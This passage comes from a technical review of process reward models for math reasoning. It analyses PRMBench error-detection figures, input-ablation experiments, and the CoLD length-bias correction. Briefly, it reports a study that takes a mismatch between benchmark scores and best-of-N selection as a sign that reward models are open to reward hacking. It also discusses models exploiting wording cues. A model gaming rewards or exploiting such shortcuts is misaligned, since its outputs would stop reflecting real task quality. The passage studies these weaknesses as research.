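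Accuracy on the two kinds of step is easier to interpret. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) compiled the figures below in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*. ThinkPRM and GenPRM are PRMs that write out a check before giving a verdict, and ReasonEval is a step classifier like Qwen's. The last column is the plain average of the two accuracies.

| Model | Valid steps accepted (%) | Invalid steps rejected (%) | Average (%) |
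|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.36 | 30.66 | 63.0 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 | 58.4 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.29 | 50.89 | 67.1 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.25 | 73.92 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 58.2 | 70.6 |
| Accepts every step | 100 | 0 | 50.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's average was only 13 points higher than that of a model that accepts every step. It accepted 9,109 wrong steps, more than two thirds of the total. GenPRM had almost the same average, but because it rejected nearly half of the valid steps.

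Part of the difference between models comes from where the cut-off lies. If the scores of valid and invalid steps follow two bell curves of equal width, the accuracies in the table put the centres of Qwen's curves 1.2 standard deviations apart, the same distance as GPT-4o's, compared with 1.0 for ThinkPRM and 0.7 for GenPRM. A stricter cut-off could then raise Qwen's average to about 72%. The bell curves are an assumption, but they suggest that the Qwen PRM can tell planted errors from valid steps moderately well, and that its usual cut-off lowers its average.

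### Which errors the models miss

The next table gives the share of invalid steps that three models rejected, by type of error.

| Planted error | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 3.5 | 5.4 | 70.4 |
| Circular reasoning | 16.3 | 22.8 | 66.2 |
| Missing condition | 18.1 | 24.1 | 34.7 |
| Deceptive step | 37.3 | 44.3 | 39.3 |
| Contradiction between steps | 37.6 | 54.5 | 74.3 |
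| Rule from another domain | 39.1 | 58.7 | 80.4 |
| False statement | 43.3 | 50.6 | 55.4 |
| Confident false claim | 60.5 | 64.1 | 56.5 |

GPT-4o's lead on redundant steps is partly due to its instructions. Song and colleagues prompted language models for a separate redundancy score, which a classifier with a single output cannot give. GPT-4o also rejected a third of the valid steps in that category. It may have an advantage in recognising the planted errors because it wrote them.

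Failing to detect missing conditions is a more serious weakness, because these omissions make a solution invalid and all three models miss most of them. In the square-root example, every calculation is right for the equation |x − 3| = 5. The model has to detect that the solution never checks whether x − 3 can be negative. A PRM that looks for lines resembling typical mistakes would flag nothing.

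Song and colleagues found that Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and ReasonEval-7B caught more errors the later they came in a solution, while the commercial language models did about equally well throughout. The study did not test why. The extra context at later steps may help, but a PRM that simply gives lower scores towards the end of a solution would show the same pattern. Training on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels could cause such a drop in scores, since they tend to mark errors too late. Plotting accuracy on valid steps by position would help to separate the two explanations.

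### Steps that count as wrong without being false

Song and colleagues define a redundant step as one that can be removed without affecting correctness. They include redundancy because extra steps use more computation and obscure the solution, and they suggest training PRMs on fewer steps with the "neutral" label to make them stricter about it. Making PRMs stricter about redundancy may be reasonable, but a redundant step can still be valid. By the definition of validity used here, a PRM is right to accept the repeated division in the gelato solution.

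The categories that are open to dispute explain only a small part of the poor result. Without the redundancy cases, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B would reject about 34% of invalid steps instead of 31%. Without circular reasoning as well, it would reject 38%, and the average of its accuracy on valid and invalid steps would rise to about 66%.

Labels within the other categories can be doubtful too. In one published case, the problem is to find a product of four cosine expressions, which equals 1/8. Step 8 of the rewritten solution introduces the formula for a sum of sines, which the problem doesn't need. The benchmark labels step 9 as wrong, even though it states that formula correctly. The first false calculation comes in step 12. The benchmark also labels step 14 as wrong, though it correctly states that the detour doesn't help. The solution still gives the right answer.

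Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B scored the detour's first seven steps between 0.64 and 0.79, close to the 0.77 to 0.88 it gave the seven valid steps before them. It missed the false calculation, but some of its other supposed misses are true statements that it scored highly.

Evaluations also differ in how they label the steps after an error. In the benchmark, an average of five or six steps follow the first wrong one, and only about one of them is labeled wrong. Some solutions return to the correct numbers, while others presumably keep building on the error. If so, a PRM trained to estimate the chance of a right answer should give those later steps low scores, which the benchmark would count as false alarms. This may partly explain why Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B accepts only 51.5% of valid steps. For ProcessBench, *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* instead treats every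 step after the first error as incorrect. Giving low scores to steps after an error can therefore hurt a PRM's results on the first benchmark and improve them on ProcessBench.

### Traces of the rewriting

If GPT-4o words the errors it plants differently from the surrounding text, a classifier can also pick them out without following the mathematics. Agrawal and colleagues give this as a reason for not training on synthetic errors, which they think can contain superficial artefacts that a model may exploit. They still use PRMBench as one of their two tests of step scoring.

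Song and colleagues write that they controlled for style to keep the difficulty of the cases consistent, but their examples make this hard to accept. The contradiction in the x² problem begins with "Incorrectly substitute", which reveals the error. The example of a confident false claim contains a recalculated product followed by "I must have miscalculated earlier." The cosine solution ends with a remark that "the mistake" did not change the result. Volunteers had to confirm that each rewrite looked like something a solver might write, but the paper reports no test of whether the wrong steps can be identified from wording alone.

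Such giveaways would make the benchmark too easy, so they can't explain why PRMs miss so many errors, but they might explain some of the successes. Qwen's PRMs catch confident false claims more often than any other category of error, and phrases such as "after a closer look" may help them do so. GPT-4o's tidy prose could also make errors harder to catch, because it may resemble the correct steps in a PRM's training data and so raise the scores of the errors GPT-4o wrote.

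The planted errors do not seem easy overall compared with natural ones. On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B located the first wrong step in 68% of flawed MATH solutions. PRM800K's problems also come from MATH, and rejecting a wrong step is less demanding than locating the first one, yet the same model rejected only 38% of the planted errors even with the simplicity group excluded. GPT-4o's errors may be subtler than those of the weaker models in ProcessBench, but doubtful labels or a different cut-off could explain some of the gap.

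Synthetic and natural errors can also differ in their effects when used for training. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that teaching a model to fix inserted errors did not match reinforcement learning, even on toy tasks with perfect checkers. The paper suggests using the model's own errors instead. It studies models that write solutions, so it is only indirect evidence about PRMs.

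An easy control for wording would be to have GPT-4o rewrite the same solutions without adding an error. Any change in a PRM's scores would then come from style. The 165 correct solutions by QwQ can't serve as this control, because a different model wrote them and a PRM can get full marks on them by accepting every step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 99.7 on them.

### What a better PRMScore is worth

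Song and colleagues also compared PRMScore with best-of-8 selection. QwQ wrote eight solutions to each problem, and seven PRMs chose among them by the product of the step scores. Averaged over MATH and OlympiadBench, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B picked the right answer 74.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B 73.4%, although their PRMScores were far apart, at 47.0 and 65.5. The correlation between the two measures (Somers' D, which runs from −1 to 1) was −0.05. Song and colleagues take this mismatch as a sign that PRMs are open to reward hacking.

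The correlation among the seven PRMs is weak evidence because their best-of-8 accuracies differed by less than three points. Across 13 PRMs and four test sets, the correlation was 0.28. Still, neither correlation supports the claim by Agrawal and colleagues, citing Song and colleagues, that one or two points of PRMScore bring substantial gains in later use.

Results from 2026 need some care because PRMBench draws on both the training and test parts of PRM800K, so a PRM trained on PRM800K may already have seen the correct version of a case. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes such PRMs from its PRMBench comparison for this reason. Agrawal and colleagues do not exclude them, and their own method, which raises the PRMScore of Qwen's 7B model from 65.5 to 68.0, trains on pairs of steps from PRM800K.

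*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* reports that its method scored 21.87% higher overall on PRMBench than Monte Carlo labeling, with the largest gains on soundness.

Song and colleagues tested language models that are now old. On MedPRMBench, which uses the same score for medical reasoning, GPT-5.4 reached 75.4, GPT-5.2 74.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 73.7. The benchmark's own PRM, Med-PRM-Reward v1.0, scored 56.1. It caught 83.8% of the wrong steps but often rejected valid ones, the opposite of what Qwen's PRM did on mathematics.

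## Removing or swapping the question and cutting out steps

Another way to learn what a reward model relies on is to remove or replace part of its input and measure how much its scores change. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce did this with PRMs and an ORM in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the problem matters less than people assume, but their results support only part of this conclusion.

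### Six edits

Xu and colleagues define the ideal reward as the probability that a solution reaches the correct outcome, given the problem. The last column of the table applies that definition to each edit.

| Edit | What the reward model receives | What the ideal score would do |
|---|---|---|
| Question removed | The solution alone | Undefined, as there is no problem to solve |
| Question swapped | The solution and an unrelated problem | Fall to about zero |
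| Numbers changed | The solution and its problem with random numbers | Fall to about zero |
| First half of steps cut | The problem and the later steps | Stay the same, as the answer is unchanged |
| Last half of steps cut | The problem and the earlier steps | Become a forecast, as there is no answer yet |
| Only the answer box kept | The problem and the final answer | Stay the same |

Two of the reward models were PRMs from the Skywork-o1-Open family, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The others were a PRM and an ORM from the open-source project RLHFlow, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH500 (500 MATH problems), OlympiadBench, Minerva Math (university-level questions) and an English version of China's 2023 university entrance exam. The exam was used only to measure score changes, not best-of-N accuracy.

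For the PRMs, Xu and colleagues used the score of the last step as the score of the whole solution. In Skywork's model card, a PRM's solution score is the average of all step scores, and only ORMs use the last step. The choice of scoring rule seems to matter little on intact input. *SCAN* (2025) used the 7B Skywork PRM and the same solution-writing model as Xu and colleagues, but scored each of eight candidate solutions by its lowest-scoring step. It reached 97.0% on GSM8K, 87.9% on MATH and 44.6% on OlympiadBench, while Xu and colleagues got 97.1%, 87.0% and 45.3% with the last step. The scoring rule could matter more after an edit, because the last line contains the answer.

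### Which edits hurt selection

The table gives the accuracy of best-of-N selection, averaged over four test sets. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated the solutions for the Skywork PRMs, and a much weaker 1B Llama model generated them for the RLHFlow models. The reward models received the edited input, but the program checked the answer in the original solution.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork PRM 1.5B, N = 16 | Skywork PRM 7B, N = 16 | Llama 8B PRM, N = 8 | Llama 8B ORM, N = 8 |
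|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Intact | 66.5 | 67.4 | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| First half cut | 65.5 | 66.4 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| Last half cut | 64.6 | 65.5 | 29.7 | 32.6 |
| Question swapped | 65.4 | 64.5 | 23.2 | 24.0 |

Two entries for the 7B Skywork PRM differ from the published averages of 64.5 for cutting out steps and 64.7 for swapping the question. The underlying results on the four test sets average 65.5 and 64.5, respectively, so the published averages are probably mistakes.

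The Skywork columns leave very little room for an effect, because even with intact input the 1.5B PRM adds only 2.1 points to the accuracy without a reward model. Assuming the test sets have their usual sizes, from 272 to 1,319 problems, each average has a standard error of about one point. Differences between rows are somewhat more precise because the problems are the same, but the 0.4 points lost by removing the question are still well within the noise. Single entries are also unstable. On MATH500 with the last half of the steps cut, the 1.5B PRM got 84.0%, 87.0% and 83.6% for N = 4, 8 and 16, and the 87.0% is higher than any result the same PRM achieved on intact input.

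Each edit has six comparisons, from two Skywork PRMs and three values of N. On average, accuracy with intact input is 2.1 points higher than with no reward model. Removing the question reduces this gain by 0.5 points, cutting the first half by 1.0, cutting the last half by 1.7 and swapping the question by 1.8. Removing the question lowered accuracy in all six comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent because they use the same problems, but the ordering of these average effects is a little more believable than any single row.

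The Llama models are a better test because selection adds 8 to 10 points for them. Without the question, the PRM keeps about 77% of its gain and the ORM about 71%. Xu and colleagues call this a minor degradation, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.7% to 68.6% for the ORM and from 69.1% to 64.6% for the PRM. Drops of that size on 1,319 problems are unlikely to be noise, so the question does help.

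### A question can be unnecessary and still be used

Removing the question may take away less information than it seems to, because solutions often begin by restating the problem, and even terse ones include its numbers. A reader who sees only "4 × 8 = 32; 50 − 32 = 18; answer 18" can check the arithmetic and guess most of the ticket problem, but can't tell whether the solver misread it. If there were really five tickets, the solution would look just as good. So the loss after removing the question mostly reflects misreadings like this one, and it is a narrow measure of how well a reward model understands problems. A weak 1B model probably misreads problems more often than a 7B model trained for mathematics, which would fit the larger loss in the Llama columns.

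Xu and colleagues could have made the test fairer by also deleting the restatements from the solutions, or by selecting only problems where a wrong solution is free of internal errors, but they did neither.

When the question was swapped, the accuracy of both Llama models fell to the baseline without a reward model or slightly below it. This shows that the reward models use the question when they have one, since a swap would change nothing if they ignored it. A perfect judge would produce the same drop, because all eight candidates are wrong answers to the swapped question. It would score them all near zero and choose arbitrarily, so its expected accuracy would be that of a random pick, which should be about 24.8%. Xu and colleagues nonetheless take the result below the baseline as further evidence that reward models favour coherence over comprehension.

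The swap shows that the Llama models use the question, but not that they are good judges. A model that only compared the names and numbers in the question with those in the solution would also lose its ability to choose, so swapping the question doesn't separate shallow matching from understanding.

### The PRM and the ORM behave alike

Every edit affected the Llama PRM and ORM similarly. The PRM lost 1.9 points and the ORM 3.0 when the question was removed, and they lost 2.2 and 3.0 when the first half was cut. Both lost all of their gain when the question was swapped. The ORM scored higher in every row.

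The PRM and ORM differ most in the row with the last half cut, where the PRM got 29.7% and the ORM 32.6%, even though only the PRM learns to score unfinished solutions. The gap is about three points and depends partly on Minerva Math, where the ORM did better on half solutions than on whole ones, so some of it is probably chance. Still, the step labels gave the PRM no visible advantage in judging unfinished solutions.

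Much of the similarity may come from how the Llama PRM was trained and scored. It was probably trained on Monte Carlo labels, because *SCAN* lists a sibling PRM from the same project as using only those. At the last step, a Monte Carlo label amounts to an outcome label, so scoring by that step compares the PRM and the ORM at the one point where their training labels match. A PRM trained on human labels, or one that scores a solution by its lowest step score, might differ more from an ORM.

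The ORM's lead isn't a general result either. RLHFlow also tested a related PRM and ORM, both trained on Mistral data, on solutions from Mistral-7B with 1,024 candidates per problem. There the PRM scored higher, with 92.4% on GSM8K and 46.3% on MATH, compared with 90.1% and 43.6% for the ORM.

### How far the scores moved

Xu and colleagues also measured the absolute change in a solution's score after each edit, |r − r*|, using the 1.5B Skywork PRM and 32 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Removing the question generally changed scores least. Cutting the last half of a solution often changed them more than cutting the first half, and keeping only the answer box changed them most, especially on MATH500 and OlympiadBench.

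The answer-box result counts against the simplest form of answer-following, in which a PRM solves the problem internally and compares answers, because such a PRM would give the box the same score with or without the steps. This evidence is limited, though, because absolute changes don't show whether scores rose or fell, and a bare answer box is unlike anything in ordinary training data. If every score fell by the same amount, the right boxes could still rank above the wrong ones. Best-of-N results for answer boxes alone would show whether they do, but the paper reports none for that edit or for changed numbers.

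A step classifier scores each step without using later ones, so cutting the last half of a solution leaves the score it had already given to a middle step. The large change means that the middle and final scores differ, as they should if the PRM forecasts success and has more information as the solution proceeds. *CRoS* (2026), which studies whether a language model's written reasoning determines its answer, objects to truncation tests on similar grounds, because cutting steps removes information as well as reasoning, and either loss can change the result.

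Of the three edits to the question, changing its numbers had the largest effect on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a dependence on numerical consistency. A sound judge would also change its scores, because a step that computes 4 × 8 = 32 is wrong if the problem now has seven tickets. The large changes on GSM8K may also partly reflect how easy its problems are. Most of its solutions are correct and start with high scores, so their scores can drop further than those of the mostly wrong solutions to olympiad problems.

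Swapping the question moved the scores less than changing the numbers did, which does support the paper's reading. The solution is wrong in both cases, so a sound score would fall to about zero. When the story matches but the numbers don't, the solution directly contradicts the question. When the question is unrelated, the PRM may fall back on whether the solution is coherent in itself, as it has to when there is no question. That would be a shortcut cue in the sense used here. But the paper shows these changes only as distributions, which don't allow a precise estimate of the effect's size.

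For each problem, Xu and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation (1 means an identical order) between the candidates' scores before and after each edit. Removing the question changed the order least, while cutting the first half of the steps or swapping the question changed it noticeably.

### Later swap tests

No later study seems to have repeated the question-removal test on PRMs. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) is the only follow-up to the question-swap test. In it, the 7B Skywork PRM's scores mostly fell sharply, while those of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B barely changed. So the Salesforce results for Skywork and Llama models don't apply to every PRM, and the PRM that is best at locating errors may be worse at noticing that a solution belongs to another problem.

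Swap tests can also be sensitive to formatting. *Poolwise* (2026) studies general reward models trained on people's preferences, not PRMs. After the marker at the end of each response was removed, four of the five core models with such a marker lost between 1.4 and 3.0 standard deviations of their margin in a random-prompt test. Anyone who cuts or recombines inputs should check that the formatting stays the same.

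### Keeping the mathematics and dropping the words

An earlier study, *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024), removed the prose from solutions rather than removing the question. It split each step into a description in words of what to do next, called a thought, and the calculation that carries it out. One copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the thoughts and another did the calculations. A tree search explored many continuations for each problem and valued each partial solution by how often it led to the right final answer. Pairs of partial solutions with clearly different values became the training data. The resulting reward models learn which of two partial solutions is better, so they aren't quite the step classifiers described earlier, but their labels depend on outcomes in the same way as Monte Carlo labels.

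Ma and colleagues trained four versions of a reward model that differ only in their input. They tested each by having it choose the best of five candidates at every step. Without a reward model, Llama solved 78.5% of GSM8K and 31.2% of MATH. The table gives the gains in percentage points for reward models built on two different language models.

| Input to the reward model | DeepSeek-Math-7B: GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B: MATH | Qwen2-7B: GSM8K | Qwen2-7B: MATH |
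|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts and calculations | +7.7 | +7.4 | +4.5 | +4.4 |
| Calculations only | +7.4 | +8.5 | +5.3 | +3.9 |
| Newest calculation only | +3.6 | +6.3 | +3.2 | +1.9 |
| Thoughts and calculations so far, plus the next thought | +0.9 | −0.2 | +3.3 | +0.2 |

Dropping the thoughts made no clear difference. The gains were close, and neither version was consistently better. The t-tests showed no significant difference (p-values between 0.44 and 0.89), though this doesn't prove that there is none.

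Xu and colleagues edited the input of reward models that were already trained, while Ma and colleagues trained a new model for each kind of input. The result from Ma and colleagues shows that the calculations contain enough information for choosing steps, so these reward models probably don't need cues in the wording to be useful. But it doesn't show what a reward model trained on full text uses, and such a model could still respond to a confident "therefore".

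The newest calculation alone gave 43% to 85% of the gain from the full text. Ma and colleagues attribute the rest to logical coherence, meaning whether a calculation follows from the earlier ones. The model with all the calculations did better in all four cases, which supports this explanation, but the improvement could also come from other information in the earlier lines, such as how far the solution has progressed.

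The reward models that judged the next thought before its calculation were nearly useless in three of the four cases. Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle to evaluate logic expressed in words. The labels could also explain this result. Each label is the value of the state after the calculation, so a sensible plan followed by an arithmetic slip can get a low value in training, and a reward model that sees only the plan can't predict the slip.

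Ma and colleagues also noticed that search guided by their reward models tended to find solutions with fewer steps, although nothing in the tree search explicitly rewarded brevity. They suspect that the search hadn't run long enough, but didn't test this. Removing the words from the steps would not eliminate such a preference, because a model given only the calculations can still count them.

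## Longer wording of the same step

A language model can pad a solution by adding steps or by using more words in each step. Using more words, as in the wordier version of the ticket solution, should not change a sound score. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps in existing solutions this way and found that the longer steps got higher scores. (This is not the Zheng of ProcessBench.) They call this length bias and propose a way to remove it.

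### The lengthening test

The team lengthened steps in two ways. They repeated a step's text within that step, or they told the language model DeepSeek-V3 to expand each step slightly, keep the number of steps the same, and leave any mistakes in place. In the published example, the problem is to write the point (0, 3) in polar coordinates. The original first step begins "Figure out r," while DeepSeek's version begins "Determine the value of r" and puts the same calculation into a longer sentence.

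The evidence for length bias is a plot of one PRM's scores against step length, for the original steps and for DeepSeek's rewrites of them. The paper doesn't name the PRM or give the number of steps. It also doesn't give the average change in score, so the test shows which way the scores moved but not how far.

The rewrites may also differ from the originals in more than length. The researchers checked 300 pairs by hand and passed 95.3% of them. If DeepSeek corrected a mistake in 5% of the steps, and each correction raised the step's score by 0.7, the average score would rise by 0.035 without any length bias. DeepSeek's polished phrasing could also raise scores. Lengthening a step by repeating its text avoids both problems, but the plot shows only the rewrites.

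When Tiwari and colleagues changed how wordy solutions were, the scores of a Skywork PRM and a Qwen PRM moved by less than 0.1 in most cases. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested a different edit in *EST-PRM*, and report that adding whole steps does inflate scores.

Some models err in the opposite direction. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini underrated individual steps of up to 200 characters by 7 to 10 percentage points and longer ones by 30. Part of that gap arises because long steps tend to come late in a solution, where GPT-5-mini was also too strict. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models that score whole solutions. One, DeBERTa, preferred a correct GSM8K answer to an incorrect one 83.7% of the time when the correct one was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct answer was concise. A correction that always marks down long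 steps could therefore make some models worse.

### The causal graph

Zheng and colleagues explain the bias with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first directly affects the second. A step determines both its length and its correctness. Correctness should affect the PRM's score, and they argue that length does too. The graph also has an arrow to the score from other properties, such as fluency, but they consider that effect minor and don't measure it.

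To remove the effect of length, they take the score of the real step and subtract the score of an imagined step that has the same length but no correctness:

corrected effect = P(c, n, ℓ) − P(c\*, n\*, ℓ)

Here P is the PRM's score, c the step's correctness, n its other properties, including fluency, and ℓ its length. An asterisk marks a reference value that stands for the absence of a property. Length is the same in both terms, so any amount it adds to both cancels out. But n changes to n\*, so any effect of fluency stays in the corrected score.

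The researchers acknowledge that nobody can write a version of a step without its correctness but with the same length, so they estimate the second term with another model. A more direct way to study length is to produce a short and a long version of the same content. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate pairs of responses designed to separate quality from wordiness, although their reward models judge whole answers. CoLD's test data already contain such pairs of steps, but the method doesn't train on them.

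### How CoLD corrects a score

CoLD combines the PRM's score with the output of a second, smaller model, the bias estimator, and with a penalty on length:

r\* = r × σ(b) − c × σ(b) − α × ℓ

In this formula, r is the PRM's score and b is the bias estimator's output. The sigmoid function, σ(b) = 1 / (1 + e^−b), turns b into a number between 0 and 1. The length ℓ is in tokens, and c is now a constant that sets the strength of the correction, rather than correctness. The main experiments use c = 1.1 and α = 0.0001, so every 100 tokens lower a step's corrected score by 0.01. The first two terms combine to (r − c) × σ(b).

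Suppose the PRM scores the short line 4 × 8 = 32 at 0.90 and the wordy version at 0.95, and that the estimator gives the wordy version a higher output. With invented values, the correction reverses their order:

| Version of the step | r | σ(b) | Tokens | (r − 1.1) × σ(b) | Length penalty | r\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.90 | 0.50 | 20 | −0.100 | 0.002 | −0.102 |
| Wordy | 0.95 | 0.70 | 60 | −0.105 | 0.006 | −0.111 |

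Since r is never above 1, the corrected score is always negative when c = 1.1. This is harmless if developers only rank solutions by their lowest step score, as the team does, but multiplying such scores would make no sense. Negative scores also don't fit the causal reading, in which c × σ(b) is supposed to estimate what a step of this length would score if correctness contributed nothing. That estimate is always larger than r × σ(b), the score of the real step.

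The size of the correction also depends on r. In the example, raising σ(b) from 0.50 to 0.70 lowers a step's score by only 0.03 when r = 0.95, but by 0.18 when r = 0.20. If two solutions contain equally bad steps, the one whose bad step is worded more briefly would therefore rank higher.

A smaller c can reverse the correction. The team tried values from 0.7 to 1.5, and 0.7 worked best on solutions by MetaMath-Mistral-7B, one of the three language models in the main tests. With c at 0.7, r − c is positive for every step that the PRM scores above 0.7, so a higher estimate of bias raises the corrected score. If the estimate rises with length, the estimator term then favours longer steps among those scored above 0.7. The 0.7 setting may have worked best on those solutions for some reason other than removing length bias.

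### What noise hides from the bias estimator

The bias estimator is a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It reads the same text as the PRM, so it could learn to recognise correct mathematics and not just length. To prevent this, the researchers add noise to its input. Each token is represented by a number, its position in the vocabulary, and they shift that number by a random amount of up to five places. By the published formula, about 12% of tokens stay the same, and the others are replaced by nearby tokens in the vocabulary, which usually have unrelated meanings. The number of tokens doesn't change, so the estimator can still use length.

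The garbling may hide less than it appears to. Each garbled token has only about ten possible originals, and the surrounding tokens narrow them down. It is unclear whether a model this small learned to recover the originals, but training favors doing so. The loss rewards the product r × σ(b) for matching the correctness labels, so the estimator can also lower the loss by predicting correctness.

Zheng and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the estimator didn't pick up the content of the steps. Without noise, average accuracy with Llama-3-70B-Instruct's solutions fell from 61.5% to 59.3%, and the solutions that the PRM chose got longer. With shifts of up to 10 or 15 places, accuracy was about as good as with five. They also show an example in which the estimator gives similar outputs for a correct and an incorrect version of a step, and attention maps that barely change between two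 sentences of equal length but different meaning. The noise clearly helps, but a few examples can't establish that no content gets through. A better check would be to measure how often the estimator's output can be used to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones of equal length. If the output depended only on length, the result would be no better than chance.

### Joint training and a doubtful formula

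CoLD can add a trained estimator to a fixed, existing PRM or train the two together. The joint training loss has three parts. The first is cross-entropy on the product r × σ(b). The second adds 0.1 times the square of the correlation between the PRM's score and step length, which pushes that correlation towards zero. The third subtracts 0.5 times the square of the correlation between the estimator's output and step length. Because of the square, this pushes the correlation towards either 1 or −1. If it settled near −1, the estimator term would favour long steps at c = 1.1.

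Zero correlation with length is also a slightly wrong target for the PRM, because longer steps can be valid more often. Suppose half of the steps are long, and that 90% of the long ones and 70% of the short ones are valid. A perfect judge's scores would then have a correlation of 0.25 with length, and the loss would penalise that judge. The researchers note that extremely short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning. The penalty is small, since a correlation of 0.25 adds only 0.006 to the loss, but a sounder target would be zero correlation among steps that are equally correct.

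The printed cross-entropy is also odd because it applies another sigmoid to r × σ(b), which is already between 0 and 1. The result can only lie between 0.50 and 0.73, so during training it could never indicate confidence that a step is wrong. The training algorithm in the appendix has the same extra sigmoid, so a mistake in a single line is less likely.

If the code follows the formula, it changes what the PRM learns. The loss would be lowest when the product is 1 for steps that are correct 90% of the time, 0.41 for steps that are correct 60% of the time, and 0 for steps that are correct 40% of the time. The scores could still rank steps reasonably well, but they would no longer be probabilities. Alternatively, r in this formula may stand for a raw output from before the softmax. A sigmoid would then make more sense, but this reading contradicts the paper's definition of r.

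### Choosing among sixteen solutions

The researchers tested CoLD by having PRMs choose among solutions that three language models wrote for problems from MATH500 and GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems. They trained their own baseline PRM, built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on the human labels in PRM800K. The table gives average accuracy on the two test sets, then the average number of tokens in the chosen solutions. The product-of-experts method comes from work on whole-answer reward models and also estimates length bias from noisy input.

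| Score used to choose | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | Muggle-Math-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged PRM | 57.9% / 440 | 48.2% / 445 | 44.8% / 350 |
| Plain length penalty | 58.2% / 398 | 48.4% / 381 | 44.7% / 328 |
| Product of experts | 59.2% / 369 | 46.3% / 391 | 43.9% / 320 |
| CoLD without joint training | 60.1% / 315 | 49.2% / 308 | 45.5% / 284 |
| CoLD | 61.5% / 258 | 49.3% / 308 | 45.9% / 276 |

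CoLD raised accuracy by 3.6 points on solutions by Llama and by 1.1 points each on those by MetaMath-Mistral and Muggle-Math. On MATH500, it got 22 more of the 500 problems right with Llama's solutions, but only one more with MetaMath-Mistral's and five more with Muggle-Math's. In a separate test on MATH500 with newer models, it raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.4% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% for DeepSeek-v3.1.

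The sixteen candidates are eight solutions and a lengthened copy of each, so a PRM is in effect choosing among eight answers. Picking an original over its copy saves tokens without changing the answer. The fall from 440 to 258 tokens is a ratio of 1.7, which is what one would see if copies were 1.7 times as long as their originals and a PRM went from always picking copies to always picking originals. Some of the saving probably comes from choosing different solutions, but ordinary best-of-N selection has no lengthened copies, so the saving there could be much smaller. The gain in accuracy can't come from swapping a copy for its original, as long as both have the same answer.

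The choice of settings probably also makes CoLD look a little better than it is. The researchers tested several penalties α on the same two test sets, and the 0.0001 used in the main results gave the best average for all three language models. With α ten times larger or smaller, accuracy on Llama's solutions was 60.6%, so the gain over the unchanged PRM was 2.7 points instead of 3.6. At 0.1, a step loses 10 points of score per 100 tokens, so length outweighs everything else and accuracy falls to 53.7%.

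### Which parts help

On Llama's solutions, the estimator alone and the length penalty alone each raised average accuracy from 57.9% to 58.2%. Together, without joint training, they raised it to 60.1%. A possible reason is that the estimator multiplies the PRM's scores by a number below 1, which shrinks the differences between them and gives the same penalty more weight. If so, a larger penalty without the estimator might do nearly as well. The published tests don't rule this out, because the penalty alone shortened the chosen solutions by only 10% and the tests vary α only within CoLD.

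Joint training without the length penalty reached 60.7%, but the chosen solutions averaged 366 tokens, compared with 258 with it, so the penalty accounts for much of the reduction in length. On Muggle-Math's solutions, the estimator alone did slightly worse than the unchanged PRM, at 44.5% against 44.8%. The ablation for MetaMath-Mistral probably contains a copying error. Its row without any correction gives 30.4% on MATH500, which is Muggle-Math's figure, while the main results give 37.0%, so the ablation overstates how much the components help.

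The team also added an estimator and penalty to three existing PRMs without retraining them. Average accuracy before and after was:

| PRM | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | Muggle-Math-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM | 59.4 → 59.9 | 46.3 → 46.5 | 43.9 → 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 59.5 → 61.7 | 49.6 → 51.0 | 45.5 → 46.1 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 61.3 → 62.2 | 54.3 → 53.4 | 45.8 → 46.3 |

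Accuracy rose in eight of the nine comparisons, and the average change across all nine was a gain of 0.6 points. The chosen solutions were shorter every time. The choice of PRM often matters more than the correction. On MetaMath-Mistral's solutions, EurusPRM-Stage1 scored 54.3% without correction, five points more than the jointly trained CoLD model.

The Qwen PRM gained most, although its scores hardly changed when Tiwari and colleagues varied the wordiness of solutions. Both results can be right, because a shift well below 0.1 may be enough to decide between a solution and its lengthened copy, which otherwise score almost the same. But the correction would shorten the chosen solutions even for a PRM with no length bias. Such a PRM would choose originals and copies about equally often, and the penalty would make it choose originals more often. Shorter choices are therefore not evidence that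 the PRM was biased.

### Effects on step validity and on training

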